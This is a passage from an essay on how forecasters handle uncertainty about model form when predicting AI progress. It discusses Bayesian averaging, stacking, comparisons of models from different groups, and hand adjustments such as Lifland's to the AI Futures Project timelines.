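|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log curve | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Logistic curve | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Probit curve | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Logistic curve, with leak-test pressure added | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Logistic curve, with temperature squared added | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| No effect of temperature | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The first five equations give almost identical results at the temperatures of earlier flights and differ only when extrapolated to 31°F. An earlier analysis used the logistic curve alone and found a 90% range of 0.5 to 1 for the chance of erosion. Averaging across equations widened the range to between 0.33 and 1, and the choice of equation contributed about 30% of the variance. The mean stayed at 0.88, so averaging did not make the launch look safer.

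The data nearly eliminated the equation without temperature, and the two with an extra term lost weight because the term improved the fit too little to justify including it. But the first three curves fit about equally well, and their weights in the last column are nearly equal because Draper gave them equal weights at the start. If he had thought one of them ten times as likely as the others, it would have stayed about ten times as likely.

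The main limit of averaging is that forecasters who weight the forms differently will still disagree if the data barely favor one form over another. Suppose that two forecasters use the 2034 and 2029 forms from the first example. One gives the slower form a prior probability of 20% and the other gives it 80%, so their mean dates are 2030 and 2033. New data then arrive that are 1.2 times as probable under the slower form. Both means move later by less than two months. Averaging has made the disagreement visible as two numbers, but they are still about three years apart. The same would happen with curves that fit METR's record about equally well.

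The weights also depend on choices that seem minor, such as the width of a prior. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter that is probably between −1 and 1. A bell-shaped prior with a spread of 10 is already almost flat over that range, so widening the spread to 100 or 1,000 makes little difference to the parameter's estimate, but it divides the model's weight by about 10 or 100.

### When no candidate is right

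Probably none of the simple curves describes AI progress exactly. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review, notes that more data reduce the influence of a bad prior, but a wrong model is a bigger problem. With enough data, Bayesian averaging puts all its weight on the candidate closest to the truth, even if that candidate is still a poor description.

The weights can also become extreme by chance. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) discusses a case with two equally bad models, which a coin can illustrate. Suppose the coin is fair, but one model puts the chance of heads at 0.2 and the other at 0.8. If 100 tosses give 56 heads and 44 tails, the odds in favour of the second model are 4^12, or about 17 million to one. A fair coin gives a result at least this uneven more than a quarter of the time.

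Something similar happens with real models. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) re-examined a well-known comparison of nine versions of a model of the economy, in which one version had received a weight of 0.99. They resampled the data 1,000 times and recalculated the weights. In 35% of the samples, a single version had a weight above 0.99, but five different versions reached that weight in different samples. The economists who published the original comparison had kept using their base version, whose weight was 0.01.

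Oelrich and colleagues show, for linear regression, that such overconfidence is likely when the candidates are few and describe the data in very different ways. They agree with Draper's advice to choose forms that "stake out the corners" of what is plausible if the forecaster can also fill in the space between the corners, preferably with a continuous family. With only a few widely spaced models, the weights will probably be too extreme. So a forecaster can get overconfident weights if the curves differ over the period of the data, and weights close to the prior if they differ only afterwards.

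*Stacking* doesn't assume that any candidate is right. The forecaster hides one observation, fits each model to the rest, and records the probability each model gives to the hidden observation. The forecaster repeats this for every observation, then chooses the weights whose combined predictions score best. In the coin example, stacking makes a good forecast from two bad models. It gives them weights of 40% and 60% because this mixture puts the probability of heads at 56%.

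Stacking could also help when a language model writes the candidate statistical models. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) replaces Bayesian weights with stacking in this setting, because there is no reason to expect the true model to be among the candidates. A method like this might make it easier to try many equations, which AI forecasters now write by hand.

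But stacking sets the weights to best predict data like those already collected, while a forecast of AI in 2035 is an extrapolation. If several curves coincide over the past, any mixture of them scores equally well, so the scores can't determine the weights. Draper suggests a more relevant test for time series. The forecaster goes back to various past dates, predicts the years that followed, and adjusts the prior weights until the forecast ranges contain the actual results about as often as they should. This requires a long history of forecasts and outcomes, but the record of AI time horizons covers less than eight years.

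### Comparing models that different people built

A forecaster can also collect models from several groups and see how far they disagree. In 1980, the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University ran ten leading economic models of the oil market under 12 scenarios, which varied factors such as demand and economic growth. In the "reference" scenario, the focus of the forum's report, the models' average forecast for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, and the spread among them implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. According to an estimate that Draper cites, governments and companies invested $500 billion based on forecasts like the forum's.

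Draper redid the forecast with all 12 scenarios, equal weights on the ten models, and an allowance for the error each model would make even under the right scenario. The 90% range widened to $20–92. About 40% of the variance came from the scenarios, 40% from the models and 20% from the remaining error, though the last share depends on an error size that Draper chose. The actual price, $14, was still just below the 1st percentile. Draper argues that the wider range would at least have led people to hedge more.

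Climate scientists use a similar split. In 2009, Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton divided the uncertainty in temperature projections among natural variability, differences between climate models and differences between emissions scenarios. For global temperature, natural variability matters most in the first few years, model differences in the following decades and emissions by the end of the century. A similar calculation for AI could show how many years ahead the choice of equation becomes the largest source of uncertainty.

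Treating the spread among models as the uncertainty assumes that the models cover the reasonable options and don't all make the same mistakes. This assumption failed for the oil forecasts in the reference scenario, where the actual price was far below the models' whole 90% range. AI models that share Jones's research equation could fail in the same way.

### Reporting each form separately

Because the weights depend so much on judgement, a forecaster can let readers choose them. Draper thinks readers should at least see each form's forecast and weight, so they can decide whether the combined result is sensible. In Jackson and colleagues' defibrillator study, for example, a single average would have hidden how much the answer depended on the equation for mortality.

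A forecaster can also report how much weight one form would need for the conclusion to change. Suppose a government wants to know whether the milestone in the first example will probably arrive before 2032. If both forms give bell curves, the chance is 16% under the slower form and 98% under the faster one. Equal weights give 57%, which is far from both. The answer is "probably yes" unless the slower form has a weight of more than 58%. A reader who disagrees with equal weights can then check whether their own weights would change the answer.

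In a nested model, the forecast can flip at a particular value of a parameter. With Jones's equation, for example, a forecaster can give the threshold for a software explosion, λ = β, and report the evidence for λ being above or below β.

This method makes no assumption about which form is more likely, but it works only for a definite question and a small number of forms. Three structural choices with two options each produce eight forecasts. A decision-maker still has to weight the forecasts, even if only roughly.

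### Adjusting the result by hand

None of these methods covers an equation that nobody has thought of. A forecaster could reserve some probability for "other", but Draper says there is no general way to decide how much to reserve or which outcomes to assign it to. His example is the 1973 oil embargo, since a forecaster could hardly have given it a sensible probability several years earlier.

AI forecasters usually deal with uncertainty about form by adjusting a model's output. When the AI Futures Project published its model in December 2025, it included its forecasters' overall views alongside the results. Lifland's 10th percentile was mid-2027. He moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes. The model also doesn't represent training data separately, and he guessed that including it would make the dates a bit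 later.

Lifland adjusted the takeoff forecast in the other direction. He raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within one year of an Automated Coder from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. The model leaves out automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which could speed up takeoff. It also leaves out the possibility that companies with plenty of AI labour would switch to research that needs less computing power. He thought unknown mistakes were, on balance, a reason to expect slower takeoff, but that these omissions mattered more.

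Kokotajlo treated the same model differently. It conflicted with his intuition that the Automated Coder was no more than five years away. He decided his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model, but he still gave the intuition some weight because it had served him well over the previous decade.

Adjustments like Lifland's have an advantage over formal averaging because they can allow for mistakes that nobody has yet written down as an equation, and they can draw on a forecaster's experience of how models fail. Formal averaging can only redistribute probability among the forms on its list, so if they all leave out the same thing, the forecast will be confident and wrong.

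The disadvantage is that a single adjustment combines several doubts. Readers can't tell how much of Lifland's year and a half accounts for a missing data constraint, how much for wrong equations and how much for possible programming errors. There is also no clear rule for changing the adjustment when new evidence arrives, whereas the weights in a formal average update automatically. Publishing the figures before and after the adjustment, with reasons, reduces these problems because readers can undo the adjustment.

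When forecasters can already write the competing forms as equations, such as an exponential and a superexponential time horizon, running and reporting both is better than making one adjustment by hand. Kokotajlo's switch to an exponential moved his date by five years, far more than Lifland's adjustment moved the median. Adjusting by hand makes more sense for the uncertainty that remains.

Lifland's record is too short to show whether his adjustments improve his forecasts. He had also chosen a later date for the superhuman coder than the *AI 2027* model gave, and by December 2025 he thought his date looked more accurate. Evidence from 2026 has pointed towards earlier dates, so both adjustments to the median may turn out to have been in the wrong direction.
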